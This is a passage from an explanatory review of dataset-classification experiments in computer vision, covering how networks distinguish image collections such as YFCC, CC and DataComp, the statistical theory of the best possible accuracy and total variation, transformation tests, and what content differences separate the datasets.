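| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | training failed |
| 100,000 | training failed | training failed |

"Training failed" means the network's error was unstable and did not fall. Accuracy on held-out images was about 33%, the chance level, even for networks that had classified every training image correctly.

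The failures show that, with this training procedure, the network cannot memorise hundreds of thousands of images, or even 30,000 if augmentation keeps altering them. In the YCD test, it trained smoothly on three million images with augmentation and quickly reached high accuracy, so it must have been doing something other than memorising. A larger network or a different training procedure might have memorised more.

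Zeng and colleagues repeated the control on images with most of the detail removed. They reduced each YFCC picture to boxes around its objects in one version and to a drawing of its edges in another. With the edge drawings, the network memorised up to 10,000 images per subset but failed with 100,000. Accuracy on held-out images was again 33% in every case. This matters for their other experiments because it rules out the possibility that such simplified pictures are easy to classify whatever the labels.

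The random subsets also rule out a fault in the procedure that lets the network identify arbitrary groups of images, since such a fault would have raised accuracy on the subsets too. Accuracy stayed at 33% on the subsets but reached 84.7% on YCD, so the three real collections must differ in some systematic way.

The control cannot show what kind of difference this is, because random subsets of YFCC have the same mix of subjects, cameras, file sizes and compression settings. The real collections differ in both content and low-level signatures, so either could account for the rise in accuracy. For example, recompressing one YFCC subset much more heavily could raise accuracy well above 33% without changing the subject matter. Liu and He looked for low-level signatures separately, by degrading the images.

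### Dataset information in features learned for another purpose

The experiments so far trained the whole network on dataset labels. Liu and He also used linear probes to test whether a network would pick up information about an image's source without those labels. Their visual encoder was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in the missing pixels of images with many patches hidden. This is a form of self-supervised learning, so it needs no labels from people.

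Only the linear classifier was trained on the dataset labels. It identified the correct YCD dataset for 76.2% of held-out images when the encoder had been trained on ImageNet-1K, not YCD, and for 78.4% when the encoder had been trained to fill in missing parts of YCD images. A network of the same design trained entirely on the dataset labels scored 82.9%, so features learned for a different task already contained most of the relevant information.

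The probes show that dataset information is easy to read from general-purpose features, but they do not establish what that information is. It may include content, since encoders of this kind are useful for recognising objects. But training an encoder to fill in missing pixels also rewards it for representing texture and fine detail. Ramos and colleagues found that visual encoders retain traces of processing and of the camera, and a linear probe by Saleknia and Sabokrou could often tell pictures from artificially sharpened copies with the same content.

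### What dataset classifiers learn about objects

Liu and He also ran the reverse test. They froze networks trained to name datasets, then trained a linear classifier on the networks' features to sort ImageNet-1K images into the 1,000 object categories. These features should be of little use for this if the networks had learned nothing about what pictures show.

| How the network had been trained | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) |
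|---|---|
| Not at all (random parameters) | 6.7 |
| Naming YFCC, CC and DataComp | 27.7 |
| The same, plus WIT | 34.2 |
| The same, plus WIT and LAION | 34.2 |
| All six datasets | 34.8 |
| MAE (self-supervised) | 68.0 |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 76.7 |

Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. Even a network with random parameters does better, because its output still varies with the image. The best dataset classifier scored 34.8%, a little under halfway from the random network's score to MAE's. The dataset classifiers were trained without labels for what the pictures showed, so they had learned something useful about objects as a by-product of learning to identify datasets.

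Liu and He infer that models learn better features when trained to distinguish more datasets, but almost all of the gain came from adding WIT. ImageNet added only 0.6 percentage points, and LAION added nothing, as one would expect if it hardly differs from DataComp.

They conclude that the bias the networks discover is relevant to semantic features, which reflect what an image shows. The result shows that the networks' features contain some information about objects, but a network may not rely much on that information when it names a dataset. Edge and texture detectors can also help both to recognise a zebra and to notice blurring. A useful comparison would be a network trained only to recognise how images had been compressed or resized, with the same mix of content in every class. If its features scored close to 6.7% on ImageNet-1K, there would be a better case that the dataset classifiers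 had learned about content. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from the 34.8% how much of the 84.7% depends on content.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros had found that detectors did much worse on other datasets than on their own. Liu and He could not repeat that test directly because the six collections don't share a set of object labels, so they used the training task of MoCo v3 instead. In this task, a network learns to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image, and different features for other images. The loss measures how badly the network does this, so lower is better.

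They trained a separate network on each of the six collections and measured its loss on held-out images from all six. They trained another network on a mixture of the collections, using one sixth as many images from each to keep the total the same. In the table, columns show the training collection and rows show the source of the test images.

| Tested on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet | Mixture |
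|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.971 | 2.216 | 1.969 | 2.332 | 1.941 | 1.940 |
| CC | 2.202 | 1.759 | 1.891 | 2.059 | 1.902 | 2.077 | 1.841 |
| DataComp | 2.668 | 1.885 | 1.772 | 2.238 | 1.787 | 2.040 | 1.822 |
| WIT | 2.083 | 2.012 | 2.161 | 1.742 | 2.236 | 2.157 | 1.915 |
| LAION | 2.764 | 1.874 | 1.801 | 2.288 | 1.779 | 2.233 | 1.847 |
| ImageNet | 2.026 | 1.970 | 2.023 | 2.004 | 2.097 | 1.742 | 1.860 |
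| Average | 2.251 | 1.912 | 1.977 | 2.050 | 2.022 | 2.032 | 1.871 |

On every collection, the network trained on that same collection had the lowest loss, but how much worse the others did varied widely. Swapping DataComp and LAION made little difference. On DataComp, the LAION-trained network had a loss of 1.787, compared with 1.772 for the DataComp-trained one. On LAION, the DataComp-trained network had a loss of 1.801, compared with 1.779 for the LAION-trained one. The network trained on YFCC did worst on other collections, especially LAION, where its loss was 2.764.

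Thus, at least in this case, when two collections are hard to tell apart, models trained on one work well on the other. Models can also transfer well from a collection that is easy to recognise. Networks recognise ImageNet easily, yet it was the best single collection to train on for YFCC images, apart from YFCC itself.

The mixture had the lowest average loss, 1.871, compared with 1.912 for CC, the best single collection. Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce bias. But the mixture did worse on every collection than a network trained only on that collection, and those specialised networks averaged a loss of 1.759 on their own images. Khosla and colleagues had found the same trade-off with car classifiers in 2012. A mixture is therefore a sensible choice unless someone knows which kind of image a network will have to handle and has enough suitable images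 to train on.

These losses do not directly measure errors in recognising objects, and their size depends on the training task. When Liu and He repeated the comparison with MAE, the differences were much smaller. Average losses ranged from 0.378 to 0.383 for networks trained on single collections, and the mixture again gave the lowest, 0.376. On DataComp images, networks trained on DataComp, on LAION and on the mixture had the same loss to three decimal places.

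### Later repetitions

In 2026, Saleknia and Sabokrou repeated the test with three newer networks: ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, EfficientViT-B3 and MViTv2-Tiny. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, and were then trained on only 10,000 images from each dataset. On YCD, accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 86.5%. With WIT and LAION added, it ranged from 68.0% to 69.9%, slightly above the 67.4% that Liu and He got with a hundred times as many images. Earlier training on ImageNet can evidently make up for having fewer images from each dataset.

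The three networks also made similar mistakes. On YCD, all of them recognised YFCC most accurately and DataComp least accurately. Saleknia and Sabokrou take this as a sign that the networks relied on the same cue, although pictures with ambiguous content could also lead different networks to the same errors.

*Faces of Fairness* (2025) applied the test to more specialised collections, used for recognising facial expressions. It trained an XceptionNet network to name the dataset each face came from. Accuracy was high, which the paper attributes to differences in resolution, cropping, background, lighting and compression.

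Chest X-rays are a stricter test because every image shows the same part of the body in shades of grey. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 front-view images from each of four public collections: NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from the United States, and PadChest from Spain. They saved all the images as JPEGs with the same compression setting and resized them to 512 by 512 pixels. No patient appeared in both the training and the test images, so a network could not succeed by recognising patients it had memorised. They also cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where machines often leave marks.

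In Dack and Dai's tests, ResNet-50 named the right collection for 99.3% of the test images, against a chance level of 25%. The score was 93.7% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and 99.0% when they removed everything except the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels. Data augmentation lowered the scores slightly, but at 99% they had little room to rise.

These precautions do not remove all processing traces. Saving every file with the same setting does not undo earlier compression, and resized images can retain signs of their original size. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture matter most and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The claim about anatomy is hard to reconcile with the 88.6% accuracy they also report from drawings that contained only the outlines of the organs. However, a separate network traced those outlines, and it may have traced them differently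 in images of different quality.

The patients may also differ between collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people under 40 made up 31.8% of the cases it analysed from ChestX-ray14, a version of the NIH collection, but 19.1% of those from CheXpert and 6.3% of those from PadChest. A network that can estimate age from an X-ray can use that estimate to help identify the collection.

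## What does a dataset classification accuracy measure?

A dataset classifier's accuracy depends on how much the datasets differ and how much of that difference the network has learned to use. Data augmentation alone raised the accuracy of Liu and He's network on YCD by about eight percentage points, with the same datasets. To describe the datasets independently of any particular network, we need to know how well an ideal classifier could do.

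### The best possible accuracy

Let p_i(x) be the density of dataset i at image x, roughly how often the process that produced the dataset yields that image. The density has to describe the process rather than the finished list of files, because anyone with the complete lists could look up every image and score nearly 100%, even if the datasets were random subsets of one collection.

Suppose that a certain image turns up at a rate of 5 in a billion in dataset A, 3 in B and 2 in C. If the experimenter draws equally from all three, the image came from A with probability 5/10. An ideal classifier answers "A" and is right half the time. In general, it picks the dataset with the largest density. Image x comes up with density (1/K) Σ p_i(x), and the answer is right in a share max_i p_i(x) / Σ p_i(x) of those cases. The product of the two is (1/K) max_i p_i(x), and adding this up over all images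 gives the best possible accuracy:

α* = (1/K) ∫ max_i p_i(x) dx.

In *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability*, Pinelis (2017) proves the equivalent formula for the smallest possible error and calls it essentially well known. If all the densities are identical, the integral is 1 and α* is the chance level, 1/K. If no image could come from more than one dataset, the integral is K and α* is 100%.

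With two datasets, p and q, the formula becomes simpler. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, so the integral of the larger density is 1 + ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx. The second term is the total variation distance, TV:

TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx, and therefore α* = 1/2 + TV/2.

Total variation (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is also the largest difference between the two datasets in the share of their images that belong to any one group. If 70% of one dataset's images and 45% of the other's are outdoor scenes, TV is at least 0.25.

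A trained network follows one particular rule, so its true accuracy is a lower bound on α*. Its measured accuracy can exceed α* only through luck in the choice of test images, which typically moves a score on 30,000 images by about 0.2 percentage points. For example, Liu and He's network distinguished ImageNet from ImageNetV2, a dataset built to imitate it, with 81.8% accuracy, so the total variation distance between them is at least about 2 × 0.818 − 1 = 0.64.

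An upper bound is much harder to get. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) points out that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) makes such assumptions to estimate the best achievable error from training data.

With three or more datasets, a single accuracy no longer determines the distances between them. Pinelis's bounds imply that 84.7% accuracy on three datasets requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.77 over the three pairs, but the individual pairs may differ widely. For example, the best possible accuracy could be 66.7% because two datasets are identical and the third is completely distinct, or because half of each dataset consists of images found nowhere else while the other halves are all alike. A confusion matrix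 would distinguish these cases, since in the first case all the errors would be between the two identical datasets.

### The same accuracy from different causes

Even with two datasets, quite different signatures can produce the same accuracy. In the earlier example, outdoor scenes make up 60% of dataset A and 40% of dataset B. If the datasets differ in no other way, a classifier can reach at most 60% accuracy on single images.

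Now suppose the two datasets have the same content, but 20% of A's images carry a watermark and none of B's do. The best rule is to answer "A" for a watermark and "B" otherwise. It gets 20% of A and all of B right, so the accuracy is again 60%. Total variation is 0.2 in both cases.

How two datasets differ matters to anyone using them. If a watermark is the only difference, cropping it out would make the datasets indistinguishable, but datasets with different content differ in what a model could learn about the world. Saleknia and Sabokrou also object to treating high accuracy as a sign that datasets differ in content. They argue that it shows only that some separable difference exists, and they propose a measure based on clustering instead.

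The classifier's confidence on each image can help tell such cases apart. With the outdoor scenes, an ideal classifier is 60% sure of every answer. With the watermarks, it is certain of its answer for a tenth of all images and only 56% sure for the rest.

### Why accuracies do not add up

Real datasets usually differ in several ways at once. Suppose that, as before, 60% of A's images and 40% of B's show outdoor scenes, and the rest show indoor scenes. Suppose also that 80% of A's files and 20% of B's are heavily compressed, and that compression is independent of scene type within each dataset. The share of images with a given scene type and compression level is then the product of the two percentages.

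| Kind of image | Share of A | Share of B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor, heavily compressed | 48% | 8% | A |
| Indoor, heavily compressed | 32% | 12% | A |
| Outdoor, lightly compressed | 12% | 32% | B |
| Indoor, lightly compressed | 8% | 48% | B |

Content alone allows 60% accuracy and compression alone allows 80%. Using both still allows only 80%, because adding content to compression does not change the best guess in any row. Heavy compression is four times as common in A as in B, while outdoor scenes are only one and a half times as common. Content does affect how certain the guess is. A heavily compressed image has an 86% probability of coming from A if it shows an outdoor scene and 73% if it shows an indoor one.

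In this example, the content difference is enough for 60% accuracy, but a classifier doesn't need it to reach 80%. An experimenter who removed the compression difference would measure 60% and might wrongly credit content with 10 of the 30 points above chance. One who removed the content difference instead would still measure 80% and might wrongly conclude that the datasets have the same content.

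Several weak cues can together give a higher accuracy than any one of them. For example, a majority vote of three independent cues that are each 60% accurate is 64.8% accurate. Some cues help only in combination. Suppose that A and B each have equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes, and that only the outdoor scenes in A and the indoor scenes in B are compressed. Neither the subject nor the compression alone helps to tell A from B, but together they identify the source of every image.

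There is therefore no general way to divide the 84.7% accuracy into a part due to content and a part due to processing. The cues overlap heavily in practice. Zeng and colleagues got 79.2% accuracy from the fine detail of images alone and 70.4% from the coarse structure alone, compared with 82.0% from the original images.

### What a transformation test can show

In a transformation test, the experimenter changes all the images in the same way, for example by blurring them or reducing them to outlines, and trains a new network on the results. The change cannot raise the best possible accuracy, α*, because anyone with the original image could apply the transformation themselves. If the transformation turns two different images into the same picture, an ideal classifier must give both the same answer, and it loses accuracy if the best answers were different. A reversible transformation leaves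 α* unchanged.

This rule doesn't hold for trained networks, because they can use only the information that their design and training allow them to find. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message. In classical information theory, it reveals as much about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but it is useless to someone who can't decode it. The paper concludes that computation can "create usable information". Similarly, a filter that brings out faint compression marks could raise a network's accuracy without adding any information to the image.

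Accuracy can also fall even when the images lose no information. When Zeng and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same fixed order, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.5%. Reversing the rearrangement would recover the original images, but the network could no longer make good use of neighbouring pixels.

A high score after a transformation is much more informative than a low one. If a network still scores 75%, whatever survived the transformation is enough to reach about 75%. If the score drops, the transformation may have removed an important cue or only made it harder to learn. Neither result shows which cues a network trained on the original images relies on. To find that out, the experimenter has to change a cue in the test images and see whether the original network's predictions change.

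The comparison also has to start from the same input. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained networks on "residual images", which contain only the differences between an image and a copy that was shrunk and enlarged again. One network's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.5%. But they computed the residuals from images at native resolution, whereas the ordinary input had already been shrunk. The residuals could therefore hold information the ordinary input lacked, so the rise doesn't contradict the rule.

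### Classifiers as statistical tests

Statisticians have long worked on a version of the same problem using two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Classical tests compare single quantities, such as average heights, and work poorly on data as complex as images. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) studied a method that trains a classifier instead. The procedure is the same as dataset classification with two datasets, plus a calculation of how likely such a high accuracy would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

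If two image collections had the same distribution, a classifier would have a 1/2 chance of correctly identifying which one each test image came from. Its accuracy on n test images would approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For 20,000 test images, the standard deviation is about 0.35 percentage points, so even 51% accuracy would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. In one experiment with 201 test images, a test based on classification accuracy detected the difference between positive and negative facial expressions in 99.7% of trials. When both samples had the same mix of expressions, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials.

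The same calculation works with more than two samples. For Liu and He's three datasets and 30,000 test images, the standard deviation under pure guessing is about 0.27 percentage points, and their result is nearly 190 standard deviations above chance. Their random subsets of YFCC, by contrast, do come from the same distribution.

The accuracy measures how well the classifier tells the datasets apart, while the test shows only whether it does better than chance. With enough test images, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. A score near chance does not prove that the distributions are the same, because the classifier may be too weak or the test set too small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 51% would pass the usual 5% significance threshold in about 88% of experiments with 20,000 test images, but in only 23% of those with 2,000. Moving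 images from the training set to the test set makes the measurement more precise, but may leave the classifier with too few to learn from.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the classifier's confidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the predicted probabilities, which can be used to calculate how much more likely an example is under one distribution than the other. Such a test could detect the content difference in the compression example above, where content changed the probabilities but never the predicted label.

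### Does distinguishability limit transfer?

Ben-David and colleagues worked out how far the difference between two datasets limits what one can guarantee about transfer from one to the other. In their terms, a model learns from a source domain S and has to work on a target domain T. For a classifier h, ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the two. Their bound, leaving aside a term for sampling error, is

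ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

H is the set of classifiers that training could produce, such as all the car classifiers a given network can implement with different parameters. λ is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in H achieves. The middle term, ½ d_HΔH, is the divergence between the datasets. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images.

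To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½ d_HΔH more often than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

Each pair of classifiers gives a rule for guessing which dataset an image came from, which names one dataset when the two agree about the image and the other when they disagree. If α is the best accuracy that any such rule achieves, then the divergence satisfies ½ d_HΔH = 2α − 1. It adds nothing to the bound at 50% accuracy and 10 percentage points at 55%. At 75% it adds 50 points, which makes the guarantee worthless in a two-class task, because a coin toss already gets half the answers right.

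The theorem assumes two classes, independent random samples from both domains, and a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of examples that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. It is useful only when λ is small. Label bias makes λ larger, because no single classifier can fit two datasets that label the same kind of picture differently. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that transfer may then fail even when the divergence is zero, meaning that the images themselves are indistinguishable.

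There are several reasons why the bound may be far above the real error:

- It allows for the worst pair of classifiers in H, and the one that training actually produces may be much less sensitive to the difference between the datasets.
- The omitted sampling term is 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled images from each domain and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With a million images and a VC dimension of 27 million, as many as ConvNeXt-Tiny has parameters, it comes to about 112, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.
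- Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target, and someone with plenty of those could simply train on them.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated four later bounds of this kind for neural networks on images of digits and on chest X-rays. In their basic form, all four bounds on the error were above 100%. Some became informative when part of the training data was used to set the network's starting parameters, because the bound then had to account only for later changes to those parameters.

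Putting a measured dataset accuracy into the formula doesn't give a guarantee either, because the formula needs an upper bound on the divergence and a trained classifier provides a lower one. Ben-David and colleagues knew this when they tested the idea on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They trained a linear classifier to separate reviews of clothing from reviews of other products and used its error to estimate the divergence. For books and DVDs the estimate was well above 1/2, too large to guarantee anything. The estimates were still useful for comparing products, since sentiment models trained on products with a larger estimated divergence from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews.

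If a network can tell two datasets apart with high accuracy, a classifier trained on one is not guaranteed to work on the other, but it may still work. The network may recognise a dataset by a watermark that any sensible car classifier would ignore. Ben-David and colleagues chose their divergence over total variation partly because total variation counts every difference between the datasets, including those that would never change a classifier's answer.

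### Distance from the visual world

Neither accuracy nor total variation says how well a dataset represents the world, but a large distance between two datasets does have an implication. Let w be the distribution of images that a perfectly representative dataset would have. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so

TV(p, q) ≤ TV(p, w) + TV(q, w).

Since ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are at least 0.64 apart, at least one of them is 0.32 or more from w, whatever w is. We can't tell from the inequality which one it is, or whether the distance is due to content or file processing.

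A small distance between p and q does not imply that either is close to w, since both can be arbitrarily far from w even if they are identical. Liu and He's random subsets of YFCC were indistinguishable, but they all consisted of pictures that people had chosen to upload to Flickr. DataComp and LAION are hard to tell apart, but both contain images from web pages that CLIP matched to their text. Pictures that never reach the web, or that CLIP matches poorly to their text, could be missing from both datasets without making them easier to distinguish.

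## Which differences in content separate the datasets?

Zeng and colleagues used transformation tests to find out what makes YFCC, CC and DataComp easy to tell apart. In each test, they trained a new network on images that kept only one kind of information, such as outlines or colours. They used the same number of images as Liu and He, and averaged the results of three repeats.

Their reference accuracy, on unaltered images, was 82.0%. It is lower than Liu and He's 84.7% because of the shorter training.

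| What the classifier received | What it kept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | Everything | 82.0 |
| High frequencies | Fine detail, without colour | 79.2 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | Most of the image, with some fine detail changed | 77.4 |
| Object contours | Outlines of whole objects | 73.2 |
| Depth map | Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1 |
| Edges | Lines where brightness changes sharply | 71.0 |
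| Low frequencies | Broad areas of light and dark, without colour | 70.4 |
| Segmentation map | The kind of thing at each pixel | 69.8 |
| Long caption | A paragraph of description | 66.1 |
| Short caption | A sentence of description | 63.8 |
| Object boxes | Names, positions and sizes of objects | 61.9 |
| Shuffled pixels | The colours, without their arrangement | 52.2 |
| Mean colour | One average colour | 48.5 |

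Guessing would give 33.3%, so even a single average colour holds some information about where an image came from.

### Captions, boxes and segmentation maps

Zeng and colleagues produced the captions with LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images in words. They then trained a language model to name the dataset from the caption alone. It was right for 63.8% of one-sentence captions and 66.1% of paragraph-length ones, which describe more of the picture. Two other language models scored within half a percentage point of these figures.

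To make the object boxes, a detector that recognises 1,203 kinds of object drew a labelled rectangle around each one it found. The classifier received only the rectangles and their labels. To make the segmentation maps, a model assigned every pixel to one of 150 classes, such as wall, sky or building, and painted each class in its own colour. The maps lose texture, lighting and the real colours, but they keep the shapes of things and include backgrounds that a box detector may ignore. That probably explains why the classifier's accuracy was 69.8% on the maps and only 61.9% on the boxes.

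The format of the input also affects accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues stored the same segmentation as 150 separate black-and-white layers, one per class, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.6%. They suggest the network handles the compact coloured version better.

### Outlines and depth

Three of the alterations keep shapes without labelling the objects. The Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm, smooths the image slightly and then marks where brightness changes sharply. Segment Anything, a neural network, divides an image into objects, and Zeng and colleagues kept only the boundaries. For the depth maps, another network estimated the distance to each part of the scene and recorded it as a shade of grey.

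All three gave higher accuracy than captions or segmentation maps. Zeng and colleagues conclude that object shapes and spatial layout vary a great deal between the datasets. But an outline often reveals the subject, such as a single shoe or a crowded street, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that shape matters more than subject.

Zeng and colleagues also gave a network two altered versions of each image at once. Object boxes and contours together reached 73.1% accuracy, the same as contours alone in that comparison, so the network gained nothing from the names of the objects. Boxes and shuffled pixels together reached 68.9%, compared with 61.5% for boxes alone and 52.2% for shuffled pixels alone, so colours evidently helped to separate images with similar objects.

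### Colour and shuffled patches

For the mean-colour test, the researchers replaced each image with a plain rectangle of its average colour. YFCC images were much darker than the others, so the network recognised many of them. It often confused CC with DataComp, whose average colours are similar. Content may explain part of the difference in brightness, since white backgrounds would make a collection brighter, but exposure and later editing also affect it.

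Shuffling the pixels in a different random order for each image preserves the amount of each colour but destroys all shapes. ConvNeXt-Tiny identified the correct dataset for 52.2% of these shuffled images. ResNet-34, an older design, reached 60.8%, so the colours contain more information about the dataset than ConvNeXt-Tiny used.

Shuffling larger pieces, by contrast, lowered accuracy only slightly. Zeng and colleagues divided a 224-pixel square into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and rearranged them, leaving each patch intact. In one comparison, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 80.2% with patches in random order, 81.0% with the same rearrangement for every image, and 81.7% with no shuffling.

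Shuffling an image's patches leaves the 256 pixels within each patch in their original arrangement. A patch may show leaves, fabric, part of a letter or plain white background, and it keeps the sharpness and compression marks of the file. The network can therefore combine small clues from many patches even when the patches are out of order. Shuffling single pixels destroys these local clues, so accuracy falls steeply.

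The test shows that a network can identify which dataset a picture came from without using the picture's overall composition. But composition also differs across datasets, since a network reached 73.1% accuracy from depth maps, which contain little besides the layout of a scene. An intact image has clues in its composition and clues elsewhere, and they overlap so much that removing one kind lowers accuracy only slightly.

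### Fine and coarse detail

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Zeng and colleagues converted the images to greyscale and separated the waves that repeat fewer than 40 times across the picture from those that repeat more often. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave at that cutoff repeats every 5.6 pixels. The broader waves form a blurred picture in which large objects are still visible, while the finer waves show texture and sharp edges.

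Accuracy was 79.2% with the finer waves alone and 70.4% with the broader ones alone. Fine detail includes content such as the texture of grass or knitwear, but compression and resizing alter it too. With a very strict filter, accuracy was higher when only waves above 150 cycles remained than when the limit was 115. No wave can exceed 112 cycles along one side of a 224-pixel image, so everything above 150 is a diagonal pattern that changes almost from one pixel to the next. A person would recognise hardly anything in such an image, so this result points towards processing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that at the lower limit, less distinctive detail had masked these very fine patterns.

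Histograms of oriented gradients gave a similar result. This method divides an image into small cells and records the directions in which brightness changes in each one. A network that received only these directions identified the correct dataset for 79.9% of images.

Zeng and colleagues tried to suppress low-level signatures with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The autoencoder compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels to one sixteenth as many numbers and then rebuilds it, so it has to drop or simplify some detail. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 77.4%, and they infer that low-level differences may matter less than content. The inference is weak because nobody measured how much of the low-level signature the autoencoder removed, and a picture blurred before compression may well still be blurred afterwards.

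### Which results are about content alone?

The captions are the clearest evidence that the datasets differ in content, because a classifier that reads only text cannot detect compression or resizing marks directly. These marks could affect its accuracy only by changing what LLaVA wrote, for example if LLaVA called a picture "blurry" or described a poor-quality image more vaguely. Nothing suggests that this happened often enough to explain accuracy twice as high as guessing.

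Object boxes and segmentation maps are nearly as clean, although a detector may miss small objects in a poor image. Zeng and colleagues repeated the box, contour and depth tests with smaller versions of the same models, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the results don't depend on having the best available detector. The models could still share a fault, and Zeng and colleagues warn that any bias in the models' training data may affect the analysis.

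Edges are less reliable evidence of differences in content, because a blurred photograph has fewer sharp changes in brightness than a crisp one of the same scene. Contours of whole objects should be less sensitive to blur. Patches, high frequencies and gradient directions keep so much local detail that a model's high scores on them could come from content, processing or both.

The captions show that content alone is enough for about 66% accuracy. Content could probably support higher accuracy, since a paragraph-long caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Researchers disagree about how much content contributes to the full 82%, partly because the datasets also differ in native resolution.

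### Do image generators inherit the signatures?

Image generators learn from collections like these, so their output might differ in the same ways. Zeng and colleagues trained three diffusion models, one on each dataset, to generate images without text prompts. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. They then trained a new network to identify which model had made each image. It got 77.6% right, not far below the 82.0% for real images.

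Zeng and colleagues conclude that generated images can inherit the bias of the training images. This is plausible, but the experiment lacks an important control, which is to train two generators separately on random halves of YFCC and test whether a classifier can tell their images apart. It might be able to, because each training run could introduce its own artifacts. In that case, some of the 77.6% accuracy would come from the training runs rather than from differences between the datasets.

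A more direct test is to train the classifier on original data and apply it to generated data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) did this with a classifier trained on three collections of web text and the output of language models that were each trained on only one collection. The classifier recognised the sources surprisingly well, so in this case the models' output retained regularities from their training data.

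The second image test avoids the problem of separate generators. Zeng and colleagues used a single ready-made generator, SDXL-Turbo, to make a new picture from each short caption. A network correctly identified the caption's source dataset for 58.1% of these pictures. Marks left by the generator could not help because the same generator made every picture, and the caption was the only link to the original dataset. The result therefore supports a real difference in content. The score is lower than the 63.8% from classifying the captions directly, as one would expect if the generated pictures left out or blurred some of what the captions described.

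### What the three datasets show

To describe the content of the datasets, Zeng and colleagues ran object detectors on the images and applied a topic model, which finds groups of words that often occur together, to the long captions. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to summarise the differences. In each of ten rounds, it received 120 different captions from each dataset, with the dataset names hidden, and listed two distinctive patterns for each dataset. It then condensed its lists into five points per dataset.

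**YFCC** has mostly outdoor scenes and people doing things together. Traffic lights, clock towers, telephone poles and buildings are among the objects that best identify it, and three of its five topics concern outdoor scenes. The summaries mention sport, concerts, city streets and landscapes. YFCC also has more kinds of object per image than the other datasets.

**DataComp** has few people and many products and digital graphics, often on a plain white background. Its images contain the fewest kinds of object. The summaries mention close-up views, brand names, logos and diagrams.

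**CC** falls between the two. Like YFCC, it includes people at weddings and concerts, but it also includes furnished rooms, clothes, logos and designs. Its images contain an intermediate number of objects.

Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote similar summaries. Zeng and colleagues also had LLaVA answer yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether they showed a product or an outdoor scene. The answers fitted the summaries, but the check was not fully independent because LLaVA had also written the captions. Volunteers in Liu and He's study had mentioned some of the same features, including scenery in YFCC, clothing in CC and white backgrounds in DataComp.

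The datasets differ in how often each kind of content appears, and many individual images don't fit the pattern. Zeng and colleagues' examples include a herd of elephants in a field from CC and a dining room from DataComp. After reading 360 labelled captions, GPT-4o named the right dataset for only 52.9% of 480 new captions.

### Later descriptions of the same collections

Other work supports parts of these profiles. Thomee and colleagues trained programs to detect 1,570 visual concepts in the full YFCC collection. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), the most common label was "outdoor", given to about 44 million of the 100 million items, while about 11 million were labeled "people". The count for "people" is probably too low, because Thomee and colleagues set the programs to avoid false alarms, which makes them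 miss many true cases.

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, compared ImageNet, CC, an older and smaller version of CC, and about 15 million images from YFCC. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an image's features as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. They grouped these patterns into 100 topics and measured how often each topic occurred in each collection. YFCC had many city scenes, landscapes and live performances. CC had especially many images with text, more than its older version, although its makers built both in much the same way. ImageNet had more animals and plants and fewer people than the web collections. The comparison didn't include DataComp.

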